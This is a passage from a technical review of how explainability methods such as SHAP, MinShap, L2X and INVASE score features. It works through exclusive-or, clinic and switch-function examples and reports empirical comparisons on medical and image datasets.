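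A related dispute concerns explanations of single predictions. In logic-based explanation, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds to the evidence in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* by constructing classifiers in which a feature of "paramount importance" has a Shapley value of zero, while an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

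The first of these results cannot occur when v is mutual information. Contributions are then never negative, so they cannot cancel out, and an indispensable feature always adds information when it is added last. The second result can occur, as it does for X3.

Defenders of Shapley values could reply that attribution and selection measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* responds that earlier work justified Shapley values by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. This is a fair criticism of that justification, because the axiom guarantees zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any set, and X3 adds half a bit to most sets.

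### Replacing the average

Averaging a feature's marginal contributions hides redundancy, since a feature that adds nothing to some sets still gets credit for the others. Like Kumar and colleagues, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) have doubts about scores that depend on every subset of the features, which they discuss in *Feature Importance*. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes the minimum of the marginal contributions instead of their average.

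They illustrate the method with a chain of variables. X1 is a random number with variance 1, and X2, X3 and Y are each the previous variable plus independent noise of variance 1. The value function is the reduction in the squared error of predicting Y, which is 1 for X1 alone, 2 for X2 alone and 3 for X3 alone. Once we know X3, also knowing X1 and X2 doesn't improve the prediction.

X1 adds 1 only if it comes before both X2 and X3, which happens in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6. X2 contributes only if it comes before X3. It then adds 2 if it also comes before X1 and 1 if it comes after X1, so its Shapley value is 5/6. X3 gets the remaining 11/6. All three values are positive, although X3 alone predicts Y as well as all three features together. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only X3.

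The method relies on a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which holds when a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set that contains it. They prove that, under this condition, a feature's minimum contribution is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others together. If the minimum is zero, the feature adds nothing to some set, so by null monotonicity it adds nothing to the set of all other features. Conversely, if it adds nothing to all the others together, one of its contributions is zero, and so is the minimum.

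Exclusive-or violates the condition, because X1 adds nothing to the empty set but a full bit to {2}. The minimum is therefore zero for both X1 and X2, so MinShap would discard the two features that determine the output. Copies satisfy the condition, but each adds nothing once the other is included, so MinShap drops both and keeps only B, losing 3 of the 4 bits. Zheng and Raskutti avoid this case by assuming only one smallest sufficient set exists.

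The condition can also fail in less artificial cases. Suppose we want to predict an illness that depends on body weight. Our dataset has patients' weights with clothes on, measured on slightly inaccurate scales, and the weight of their clothes. The weight of the clothes doesn't help predict the illness on its own, but it does once we know the reading on the scales, because we can subtract it. MinShap would discard the weight of the clothes, which loses useful information unless the dataset also includes body weight itself.

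Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity by assuming that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, and that the outcome does not cause any feature. The derivation fails in cases like this one. When the dataset includes body weight, both assumptions are met but null monotonicity does not hold, although the theorem's conclusion does.

Catav and colleagues instead score each feature by the most it adds to any subset of the others. They prove that this is the smallest score that meets two requirements: a feature must get at least what it adds to all the others together, and removing other features must never raise its score. In their example, f1 gets 0.75 bits and f2 and f3 get 0.25 each, however many copies of f1 we add. The scores no longer sum to the total information.

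The next table gives each rule's scores, in bits, for the example with two copies of A and for exclusive-or with the noisy copy X3.

| Score of a feature | Each copy of A | B | X1 and X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds first | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| What it adds last | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum (Catav and colleagues) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

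Both the maximum and the last contribution rank X1 and X2 above X3. All the rules treat the copies A and B alike, so none of them singles one out. The maximum suits a scientist who wants to list every promising gene, including duplicates, but not one who can run only two tests.

### MinShap on data

When null monotonicity holds, the minimum contribution and the last contribution identify the same features as redundant. The simpler method, LOCO (leave one covariate out), leaves out one feature at a time and measures the increase in error. The argument for MinShap is that LOCO becomes unreliable on finite samples when features are correlated, because one can substitute for another.

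Zheng and Raskutti compared the two on four simulated problems with 20 features, of which eight or ten were relevant. They ran each problem 100 times with 3,000 samples, using 50 random orders of arrival and boosted decision trees. They also included the lasso and GCM, a test of whether a feature and the outcome remain correlated after accounting for the other features. The table shows each method's consistency, measured as the average overlap between the sets of features it selected in two runs. A score of 1 means it selected the same set every time.

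| Simulated problem | MinShap | LOCO | GCM | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear with some products | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Non-linear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Interactions that switch on and off | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The lasso was very consistent on the last three problems but often selected the wrong features. MinShap was more accurate than the other three methods. LOCO tended to keep too many features and GCM too few. Zheng and Raskutti also ran LOCO on many random halves of the data and kept the features it chose most often. This version roughly matched MinShap on three of the four problems but took much longer.

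These simulations are a limited test of null monotonicity. In the first and third problems, the main interactions are between features with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, so each feature is somewhat informative by itself, unlike in an exclusive-or problem. MinShap also needs plenty of data and few relevant features. With small samples, it missed many relevant features, and LOCO and GCM did better.

On a dataset of California house prices, MinShap with a random forest kept only income, latitude and longitude. LOCO kept seven of the eight features, and the resulting model's squared error was 7% lower. The features MinShap dropped were therefore not all redundant.

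### How often does this matter?

If a feature adds more information when it is included first than when it is included last, that suggests redundancy, and the reverse suggests synergy. In the examples above, a copy of A adds 3 bits when included first and nothing when included last, while X1 adds nothing first and 0.47 bits last. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, measure synergy by subtracting each feature's first contribution from its last and averaging over the features.

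A full decomposition into redundant, unique and synergistic parts would be more informative, but Westphal and colleagues note that it would have more than 10^22 terms for nine features. Researchers also disagree on how to define the parts. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews many competing measures, including several that use only entropies and mutual information to identify which effect dominates.

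Synergy appears to be common but weak in the one medical dataset that Li and colleagues examined closely, a set of 12,000 intensive-care patients. They searched half of the patients for synergistic pairs among 351 candidates and found 51, of which 36 replicated in the other half. The strongest pair in the whole dataset, a coma score and blood oxygen pressure, had a synergy of only 0.013 bits. SynAFA did well on this dataset with a small budget, but it did equally well without its pair scores. Redundancy makes it unreliable to score a set by adding up its features' separate scores, because M identical copies of a feature are counted M times. When Li and colleagues revised SynAFA's selections to raise a total of this kind, accuracy never improved significantly and often fell.

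Rankings by Shapley value can work well when features interact less. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions* (Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, 2024) compared such rankings with direct searches for the best subset, using synthetic data with known relevant features. The rankings came from SAGE and from Shapley effects, a similar score based on the model's output instead of its performance. With logistic regression and about 18 cases of the rarer class per feature, an exact search found the right five features most often, followed by SAGE and Shapley effects. The exact search was also the most stable across resamples of the data, scoring 0.94, compared with 0.85 for Shapley effects, 0.82 for SAGE and 0.67 for a search that adds one feature at a time.

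With only five cases per feature, no method reliably found the right set, and Shapley effects were slightly more stable than the exact search (0.81 against 0.77). So the amount of data mattered at least as much as the choice between ranking and searching. Wallsberger and colleagues did not vary the correlation between features, however, so their results don't show how well the rankings would work when features are nearly identical.

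## What happens when a feature speaks against the prediction?

A feature can count against the outcome that the model predicts for a given input. SHAP gives such a feature a negative score for that outcome. A selector such as L2X chooses a set of features based only on how well the set reproduces the model's whole output distribution, so it doesn't show which features count against the outcome.

### Two tests against one

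Suppose half the patients in a clinic have a disease, and a model combines three tests for it. Tests A and B are each right about 88% of the time, and test C is right about 95% of the time. Their errors are independent. For one patient, A and B are positive and C is negative.

The calculation is simplest in log-odds, using natural logarithms. Even odds correspond to 0. Positive results on A and B each multiply the odds of disease by about 7.4, which adds 2 to the log-odds each time. A negative result on C divides the odds by about 20, which subtracts 3. The total is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

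Let v(S) be the log-odds of disease given the results in S. Each result then adds the same amount whichever subset it joins, so the Shapley values are 2, 2 and −3. The table shows what a reader would conclude from each subset and how far that is from the full prediction.

| Results known | Probability of disease | KL divergence from the full prediction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.16 |
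| A or B | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.05 | 2.39 |
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| C and one of A and B | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| all three | 0.73 | 0 |

The two results with the highest signed scores, A and B, give 0.98, which is much more confident than the model. If we rank by absolute size instead, C comes first, and C alone gives 0.05.

A selector with k = 1 picks A or B, which gives a prediction of 0.88. With k = 2, it picks C and one of the positive results, which gives 0.27. In KL divergence, 0.27 is closer to the full prediction of 0.73 than the 0.98 given by both positive results, but it would lead a reader to think the patient is probably healthy. Every pair gives a prediction further from 0.73 than one positive result does, or even no results at all.

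INVASE's penalty avoids the bad pairs. The best choice is all three results if λ is below 0.053 bits and none if it is higher.

SHAP-KL, which computes Shapley values for the KL divergence with its sign reversed, gives A and B 0.42 bits each and C −0.68 bits. Unlike the sign of a log-odds score, the sign of a SHAP-KL score shows whether a result moves the estimate towards or away from the model's full prediction, whatever that prediction is. For a patient with the opposite three results, the model's probability of disease is 0.27. The log-odds scores become −2, −2 and 3, while the SHAP-KL scores stay the same.

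### Why a second result can make the estimate worse

Averaged over all patients, more test results always help. Test A alone carries 0.47 bits of information about the disease, and A and C together carry 0.82. The estimate from two results is also an average, taken over patients whose third result differs.

Among patients with a positive A and a negative C, about a third have a positive B, and the model gives them a probability of 0.73. The rest have a negative B and a probability of 0.05. The estimate of 0.27 is correct as an average for the group, but the model doesn't give that probability to any patient in it.

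For the larger group, learning C after A reduces the divergence from 2.66 bits to 0.25. For the smaller group, which includes our patient, it increases the divergence from 0.12 bits to 0.67. The reduction is larger than the increase and affects more patients, so learning C reduces the divergence on average. L2X can choose a different pair of features for each patient, but with k = 2 it has to choose a pair even for this patient, who has no good one.

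### Scores as weights of evidence

The numbers 2, 2 and −3 have a name that is older than SHAP. The weight of evidence e for a hypothesis h is

log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) build an explanation method on this quantity in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. If a fever doubles a patient's odds of having flu, the fever's weight is log 2, however common flu is. Drawing on philosophy and cognitive science, they argue that people explain by contrast, for example by saying that a fever fits flu better than a cold. A signed score expresses this kind of contrast because it measures support for one hypothesis over another. In interviews with ten machine learning practitioners, most used the explanations successfully, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability.

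When pieces of evidence depend on each other, the weight of each piece depends on what we already know. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues add up the weights in a single order, whereas Shapley values average over all orders.

Even with independent evidence, a Shapley value in log-odds can differ from the weight of evidence. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) derives exact Shapley values for a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. It averages the log-odds over the hidden features, so each score equals the feature's weight of evidence minus its average weight in the population. In the clinic this average is zero, because each test is equally likely to count for or against the disease by the same amount.

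If v is the probability of disease instead of its log-odds, the Shapley values are 0.33, 0.33 and −0.44. On either scale, swapping the two classes reverses the sign of every Shapley value.

### Label leakage

In *Don't be fooled* (2023), Jethani and colleagues treat this dependence on the class as a risk. They call a method class-dependent if its scores for an input change with the class being explained, as those of SHAP, LIME and FastSHAP do. A distribution-aware method measures how far the output distribution moves when features are hidden, without singling out a class. Under such a method, an explanation is better the closer it keeps that distribution to the full prediction. SHAP-KL is distribution-aware, and so is REAL-X, a selector with nearly the same objective as L2X.

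Jethani and colleagues define an explanation as the set of features with the highest scores. Suppose a patient's discharge summary contains "denies chest pain" and implies a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation that omits "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. They call this label leakage and prove three results about it.

The first concerns methods that use the true label. Such a method can choose features that predict the label better, on average, than all the features do. In their example, x1 is a random number between 0 and 1, x2 is always 0.5, and the probability of a positive label is (x1 + x2)/2. The method shows x1 if x1 favours the label that occurred, and otherwise shows x2, which is uninformative. If x1 = 0.2, the true probability of a positive label is 0.35. When the label is positive, the method hides x1 and the reader's estimate rises to 0.5. When the label is negative,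 the reader sees x1 and still estimates 0.35, because x2 never varies. The average log loss is 0.94 bits with both features and 0.79 bits with the one the method shows.

The second result is that an explanation computed only from the input cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. This also covers SHAP when we use it to explain the predicted class, since the model computes that class from the input.

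That guarantee holds only on average. The third result is that an explanation of the predicted class can still make that class look too likely for particular inputs. Suppose x1 is 1 for 80% of inputs and x2 is independently 1 for half of them. The model's probability for class 1 is 1 if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and 0.5 otherwise. At the input (0, 0), that probability is 0.5, but if a method shows only x2, the reader will estimate 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

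Distribution-aware methods can also overstate the predicted class, which weakens the third result as an argument for them. In the clinic, the selector with k = 1 gives 0.88 instead of 0.73. SHAP-KL ranks A and B above C, so its top two, like SHAP's, give 0.98. Jethani and colleagues describe the subsets from distribution-aware methods as calibrated to the model's probability, which is too strong a claim for single predictions. However, a selector based on KL divergence does penalize overstatement, and with k = 2 it rejects the pair that gives 0.98.

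Leakage also depends on leaving scores out of the explanation. A doctor who sees all three scores, 2, 2 and −3, can add them up to recover the model's prediction. A doctor who sees only the top two could do the same if the explanation also gave the total of the omitted scores, which can always be calculated because Shapley values add up to a known amount.

### Hearts, retinas and discharge notes

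Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on three medical tasks. One model detected a conduction fault called right bundle branch block in ten-second electrocardiograms (ECGs), another graded diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale from retinal photographs, and the third predicted readmission within 30 days from discharge notes. The methods scored 0.08-second segments of the ECGs, 32-by-32-pixel squares of the photographs, and word fragments in the notes.

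To evaluate a method, the researchers revealed each input's features from the highest score to the lowest and recorded the log-likelihood of the true label at each step. The inclusion curve plots this log-likelihood against the share of features revealed, and the area under it is the method's overall score. Overall scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The probabilities came from a separate network trained on randomly masked inputs so that it could handle missing features.

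On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods did better with some of the features than with all of them when they explained the true label. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly stayed below the level reached with all the features. They exceeded it slightly in two cases, which would be impossible with exact probabilities, so this excess indicates the size of the evaluation network's errors. The class-dependent methods exceeded it by more, which suggests that most of their excess was leakage.

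We rarely know the true label of the case we want to explain, so the next table gives the scores when class-dependent methods explain the predicted class. SHAP-S is a version of SHAP that approximates the conditional rule in the same way as SHAP-KL, while the ordinary SHAP in this test replaces hidden features with fixed values.

| Method | Type | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
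| REAL-X | distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP | class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
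| Grad-CAM | class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |

A distribution-aware method came first on the ECGs and the retinal images, but the type of method did not determine the ranking. Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients inside an image network, almost matched REAL-X on the ECGs. REAL-X did badly on the retinal images and failed to train on the notes. LIME and SHAP-S did best on the notes, though their 95% intervals overlap with SHAP-KL's.

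The retinal scores are also low in absolute terms. The test images were divided equally among the five grades, and giving every grade a 20% chance would score −1.61. SHAP and SHAP-KL score only slightly higher.

The cleanest comparison is between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, which differ only in the value function. SHAP-KL was clearly ahead on the ECGs, slightly ahead on the retinal images and slightly behind on the notes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461, a large gap but a plausible one with that many classes.

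In principle, the evaluation favours distribution-aware methods. Jethani and colleagues prove that, without access to the true label, the highest-scoring ranking is the one that keeps the KL divergence lowest on average as features are revealed. None of the methods they tested optimises that quantity directly, so class-dependent methods can still score higher.

### Later tests of signed scores

Two studies from 2025 show how much the treatment of negative scores affects such comparisons. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) also revealed features in order of their scores, but recorded the probability of the predicted class instead of the log-likelihood of the true one. An explanation therefore scores better if the first features it reveals push the probability above its final value. In the clinic example, revealing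 A, B and C in that order takes the probability of disease from 0.5 to 0.88, then to 0.98, and finally to 0.73.

SHAP averaged 0.546 on this measure over ten datasets, below the 0.584 for a random order, though it might be expected to do well. It beat the random order when Li and Ting hid the most important features first. Their own method, DFAX, scored 0.771 when they revealed features instead. Like SHAP, DFAX is class-specific. It scores a feature by how much more typical its value is of the predicted class than of the others. SHAP's poor result therefore doesn't count against signed scores in general. Li and Ting attribute that result to the artificial inputs SHAP creates by mixing values from different cases, although their evaluation also filled hidden features with random numbers.

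*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) examined a test that removes the highest-scoring features and retrains the model on the rest. If accuracy stays high, the explanation scores poorly. On three image datasets, three gradient-based methods all did worse than random removal when 90% of the features were removed.

Cai and colleagues attribute much of this to negative scores. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves those with the most negative scores, which can be very informative. In the clinic example, removing tests A and B would leave C, the most accurate of the three.

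With several classes, removing high-scoring features can even make the remaining features more informative. Suppose stripes are strong evidence for "zebra" and weaker evidence for "tiger". In pictures of zebras, stripes get high scores, so the test removes them. In pictures of tigers, they get negative scores because they favour "zebra", so they stay. The retrained model can then learn that any picture that still has stripes shows a tiger.

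Ranking features by absolute value removes evidence both for and against the prediction. In one example, this brought the retrained model's accuracy to 6% below that of random removal. Cai and colleagues instead kept the features with the highest signed scores and removed the rest. Integrated gradients, which they expected to be best on theoretical grounds, then came first on all three datasets. The same scores can therefore look worse than random or better than their competitors, depending on how the test treats negative scores. These experiments did not include SHAP or a selector, but the problem applies to any signed ranking.

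A feature can have a negative score for a class without being evidence against that class in the ordinary sense. Suppose a classifier's raw scores are 1 for "cat" and 0 for both "lynx" and "dog", which gives "cat" a probability of 58%. Pointed ears then add 1 to the raw score for "cat" and 2 to the raw score for "lynx". The probability of "cat" falls to 47%, even though the ears made the animal look more like a cat.

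### When one class is the right question

Jethani and colleagues accept that class-specific scores can be useful. If a model predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing, chemists want to know which parts of a molecule raise that probability so that they can design better ones. The class being explained is then the same for every molecule, and it matters whether a part raises or lowers its probability. A selector might include a part that lowers the probability because it is informative, without showing the direction of its effect. They leave open how best to evaluate such explanations, since their own inclusion curves measure something else.

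The remaining concern is how much users have to read, because the explanation for one class can mislead them unless they also look at the explanations for the others. When scores are in log-odds, two classes take no extra effort because the second set of scores is the first with its signs reversed, but with ten classes users have ten sets to compare.

Lemaire and colleagues reduce these to one score per feature by adding the absolute values over all classes, but this discards the direction of the feature's effect. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* that scores based on a divergence also lose this direction. Their alternative gives each feature a set of multipliers, one per class.

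Suppose an animal's ears change a prediction from 50% cat, 25% dog and 25% fox to 50%, 40% and 10%. Noé and colleagues' method would record that the ears leave "cat" unchanged, multiply "dog" by 1.6 and multiply "fox" by 0.4. The contributions of all the features combine to give the full prediction, and the researchers prove that theirs is the only division that satisfies versions of the Shapley axioms for whole distributions. The explanation shows whether each feature raises or lowers the probability of every class, but it requires one number per class for each feature.

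## Can a feature count as relevant if the model does not use it?

Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income and debts as inputs, but not their postcode. People in some postcodes earn more than people in others, so an applicant's postcode gives some information about their income. Although income is an input, it doesn't affect every decision. For example, the model rejects one applicant whose debts are so high that it would have rejected them at any income.

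A model can "use" a feature in three senses. Changing that feature alone may change the output in at least some cases. The feature may be correlated with another input that affects the output in this way. Or the feature may be needed to determine a particular prediction. Much of the argument about SHAP and selectors is between people who mean different things by "use".

### Credit for an unread feature

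In the earlier exclusive-or example, a model outputs 1 if X1 and X2 differ. A third feature, X3, agrees with the output 90% of the time, but the model does not use it. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 1 and X3 agrees with it.

Under the marginal rule, revealing X3 never changes v, because the model ignores X3. Under the conditional rule, learning that X3 = 1 raises the probability of the output from 0.5 to 0.9 unless we already know both X1 and X2. X3 therefore adds 0.4 to every subset except {1, 2}, and its score is 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.267.

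| SHAP scores for the output 1 | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Conditional rule, X3 agrees | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.267 |
| Conditional rule, X3 disagrees | 0.383 | 0.383 | −0.267 |

With conditional removal, X3 gets more credit than the combined credit of the two features that determine the output, even though the model does not read X3. When X3 does not match the prediction, it gets negative credit.

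Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a defect. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. The conditional rule still gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while the fixed-value rule gave them zero. They worry mainly about fairness audits, where a conditional score could suggest that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not. The null-player axiom does not rule out such scores, because it applies to v, and X3 does change v.

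Conditional scores can also be sensitive to small changes in the data. If each of a patient's values is unique in the dataset, any single value identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over all the orders then gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would make all ten scores identical. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

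Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) argued that the conditional rule confuses association with causation, and recommended the marginal rule for almost all purposes. The marginal rule shows how the prediction changes when we set an input to a different value. This intervenes only on the model's inputs. If an applicant's income rose in real life, their debts might also fall, and the marginal rule does not account for that.

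### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to the marginal rule, which Frye and colleagues pressed in 2021, is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Suppose two features are copies of the same fair bit, and a model uses them to predict a cost. It outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). It also outputs 0 for (0, 1) and 5 for (1, 0). These last two combinations never occur, so no training example corrected the model's outputs for them.

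At (1, 1), the marginal rule gives the first feature a score of 1.5 and the second a score of −1. If the 5 were a 1, the scores would be 0.5 and 0, although the model would make the same prediction for every real case. The conditional rule gives each feature 0.25 in both versions. It would give the same scores for a model that used only the first feature and for one that used only the second, so its scores don't distinguish these models.

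Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that limits the marginal rule to realistic combinations of values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues for the conditional rule for finding which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data, because the marginal rule's unrealistic inputs are a drawback for that purpose.

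Users may not share this concern about realism. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that analysts rated one variant of SHAP the clearest, although it draws every hidden feature independently and so creates even more impossible combinations. The researchers suggest that people may find it easier to reason about a model than about complicated distributions, though a clear explanation can still fail to tell users what they need to know.

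The conditional rule is the wrong tool for finding out which inputs a model uses, as is the marginal rule for finding out what an input reveals about the output. More data won't help in either case. An auditor who suspects that a lender's decisions track ethnicity through other variables needs to know what ethnicity reveals about those decisions, even if the model never uses ethnicity as an input.

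### A selector can pick a proxy

Because mutual information is defined by ordinary conditional probabilities, L2X and INVASE take the conditional side by construction.

In the exclusive-or example, suppose L2X can show only one feature. For the 90% of inputs where X3 agrees with the output, showing X3 leaves an expected log loss of 0.152 bits, while showing X1 or X2 leaves one bit. The best selector therefore shows X3 for these inputs, even though it is the one feature the model doesn't use. INVASE would do the same for any penalty λ between 0.152 and 0.848. It would show nothing if the penalty were higher, and both X1 and X2 if it were lower.

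If X3 always agreed with the output, it would be a sufficient subset by itself. A selector with a penalty would then explain every prediction with X3, even though X3 has no effect on the model.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a score that tests a feature alone can be substantial for a variable that is only correlated with the real signal and adds nothing once we know the other variables.

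Whether a proxy is a bad explanation depends on what the reader uses it for. Someone can use an applicant's postcode to predict the lender's decision, but moving house won't help the applicant get a loan, because the model does not use postcode.

### A causal alternative to L2X

Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, object that L2X and INVASE maximise mutual information, which doesn't always reflect causal influence. They start from a measure of what happens to the output when we cut the connections from a set of features and feed in independent draws instead. If the features don't influence one another, this measure equals

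I(X_S; Y | X_rest)

where X_rest contains all the features outside S. L2X looks for features that reveal the output when we show them, whereas this objective looks for features whose removal leaves the output most uncertain.

When k = 1, the new objective does not select the proxy, X3. Removing X3 loses no information, because X1 and X2 still determine the output, while removing X1 loses 0.47 bits. But when k = 2, the objective selects a pair that includes X3, even though the model does not read it. Removing X1 and X3 loses a full bit, because X2 alone gives no information about the output. Removing X1 and X2 loses only 0.47 bits, because X3 still gives a good deal of information.

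The derivation assumes that the features (here, image patches) are independent of one another, so this doesn't contradict it. But proxies exist only when features are dependent, so the assumption excludes the cases that make the causal criticism important.

In practice, Panda and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty by running the original model on images with the selected patches set to zero. This is the fixed-value rule, under which a feature the model does not use has no effect. They compared their method with L2X and two gradient-based methods on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, T-shirts from shoes, and birds from trucks.

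They measured how often the model made the same prediction from the selected patches alone as from the whole image. They also measured what they call the average causal effect, which is how much higher the output's probability was with the selected patches than with the same number of random patches. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and amount shown | Same prediction, causal method | Same prediction, L2X | Causal effect, causal method | Causal effect, L2X |
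|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 patches | 0.953 | 0.942 | 0.351 | 0.318 |
| Clothing, 6 patches | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Birds and trucks, 30% of pixels | 0.720 | 0.600 | 0.130 | 0.080 |

The causal method outperformed L2X in 17 of 18 comparisons. Many of the gaps on digits and clothing were small, but those on birds and trucks were larger. INVASE was not among the methods compared.

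These results are weak evidence for the causal argument. Both measures run the model on images with patches set to zero. The new selector is trained the same way, while L2X is trained with a separate predictor. Despite its name, the second measure records how well the selected patches support the output when they are shown, not what happens when they are removed. No task included a feature the model was known to ignore.

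### What it takes to fix a prediction

The criticism from logic concerns the third meaning of "use", in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal fixing set. A fixing set is a group of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and it is minimal if removing any feature would lose that guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant in this sense.

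SHAP violates both conditions for the switch function, where Y equals X2 if X1 = 0 and X3 otherwise. At (0, 1, 0), the only minimal set of features that fixes the output is {X1, X2}. X3 is therefore irrelevant, yet its SHAP score is −0.125.

At (0, 1, 1), the output is again 1, and fixing the features in either {1, 2} or {2, 3} is enough to guarantee it. All three features are now relevant, but the switch, X1, has a SHAP score of zero. Learning that X1 = 0 raises the probability that the output is 1 by 0.25 if we know only X2, and lowers it by 0.25 if we know only X3, so the two contributions cancel. Huang and Marques-Silva's first example is this function with its two branches swapped.

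They also checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input, and in 11.9%, a relevant feature scored zero. Each function has 16 inputs, so these figures overstate how often the problem affects a single prediction. Irrelevant features outranked relevant ones for about 10% of all inputs.

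In decision trees trained on six small datasets, such reversals occurred for 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset. The rate was highest for a larger version of the switch function, in which two features determine which of four others is the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that functions with these mismatches exist for any number of features above two or three.

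*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* found reversals for 19.7% of the possible inputs to a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. For one patient, age together with either the place of residence or the absence of vomiting is enough to determine the diagnosis. The absence of petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, is irrelevant in the logical sense, but its score is −0.143, compared with 0.045 each for residence and the absence of vomiting.

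The negative score is reasonable if we read it as evidence. In this tree, petechiae are evidence for the disease, so their absence counts against it, even though the other facts determine the tree's output. Similarly, X3 in the switch function counts against an output that other features guarantee.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* also connects relevance to changing a prediction. A feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose change would alter the output. At (0, 1, 0), changing X1 or X2 alone is enough, and X3 never needs to change, so X3 is irrelevant. But flipping the switch, X1, changes the output there only because X3 is 0, and would do nothing if X3 were 1. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that an irrelevant feature's value is "absolutely unimportant" for keeping or changing the prediction.

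Huang and Marques-Silva also found that the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs from the six datasets. They used uniformly distributed inputs, so the features were independent and the choice between marginal and conditional removal can't explain the mismatch. Some of the mismatch may come from ties, which are common in simple functions and which small estimation errors would break. But for 70% of the inputs, the software put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order.

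### Corrected SHAP scores

The same group of researchers later concluded that the fault lay in SHAP's value function and not in the Shapley value. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, replace the expected output with

v(S) = 1 if S fixes the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a voter matters if joining a losing coalition makes it a winning one. Similarly, a feature gets credit whenever adding it to a set of features makes that set a fixing set. An irrelevant feature never does this, so its score is always zero.

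| Input to the switch function | Minimal fixing sets | SHAP scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | {1, 2} | 0.25, 0.375, −0.125 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 0, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 |

*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also draws on the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that gives every subset the same weight.

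Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give a simple example of the problem in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model with two binary features outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x2 = 0 and 1.5 if x2 = 1. At (1, 1), x1 alone determines the output, but SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 0.25. The expected output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1.25 with only x2 known, and 1 with only x1 known. Learning x1 therefore raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, and SHAP averages these two changes to 0.

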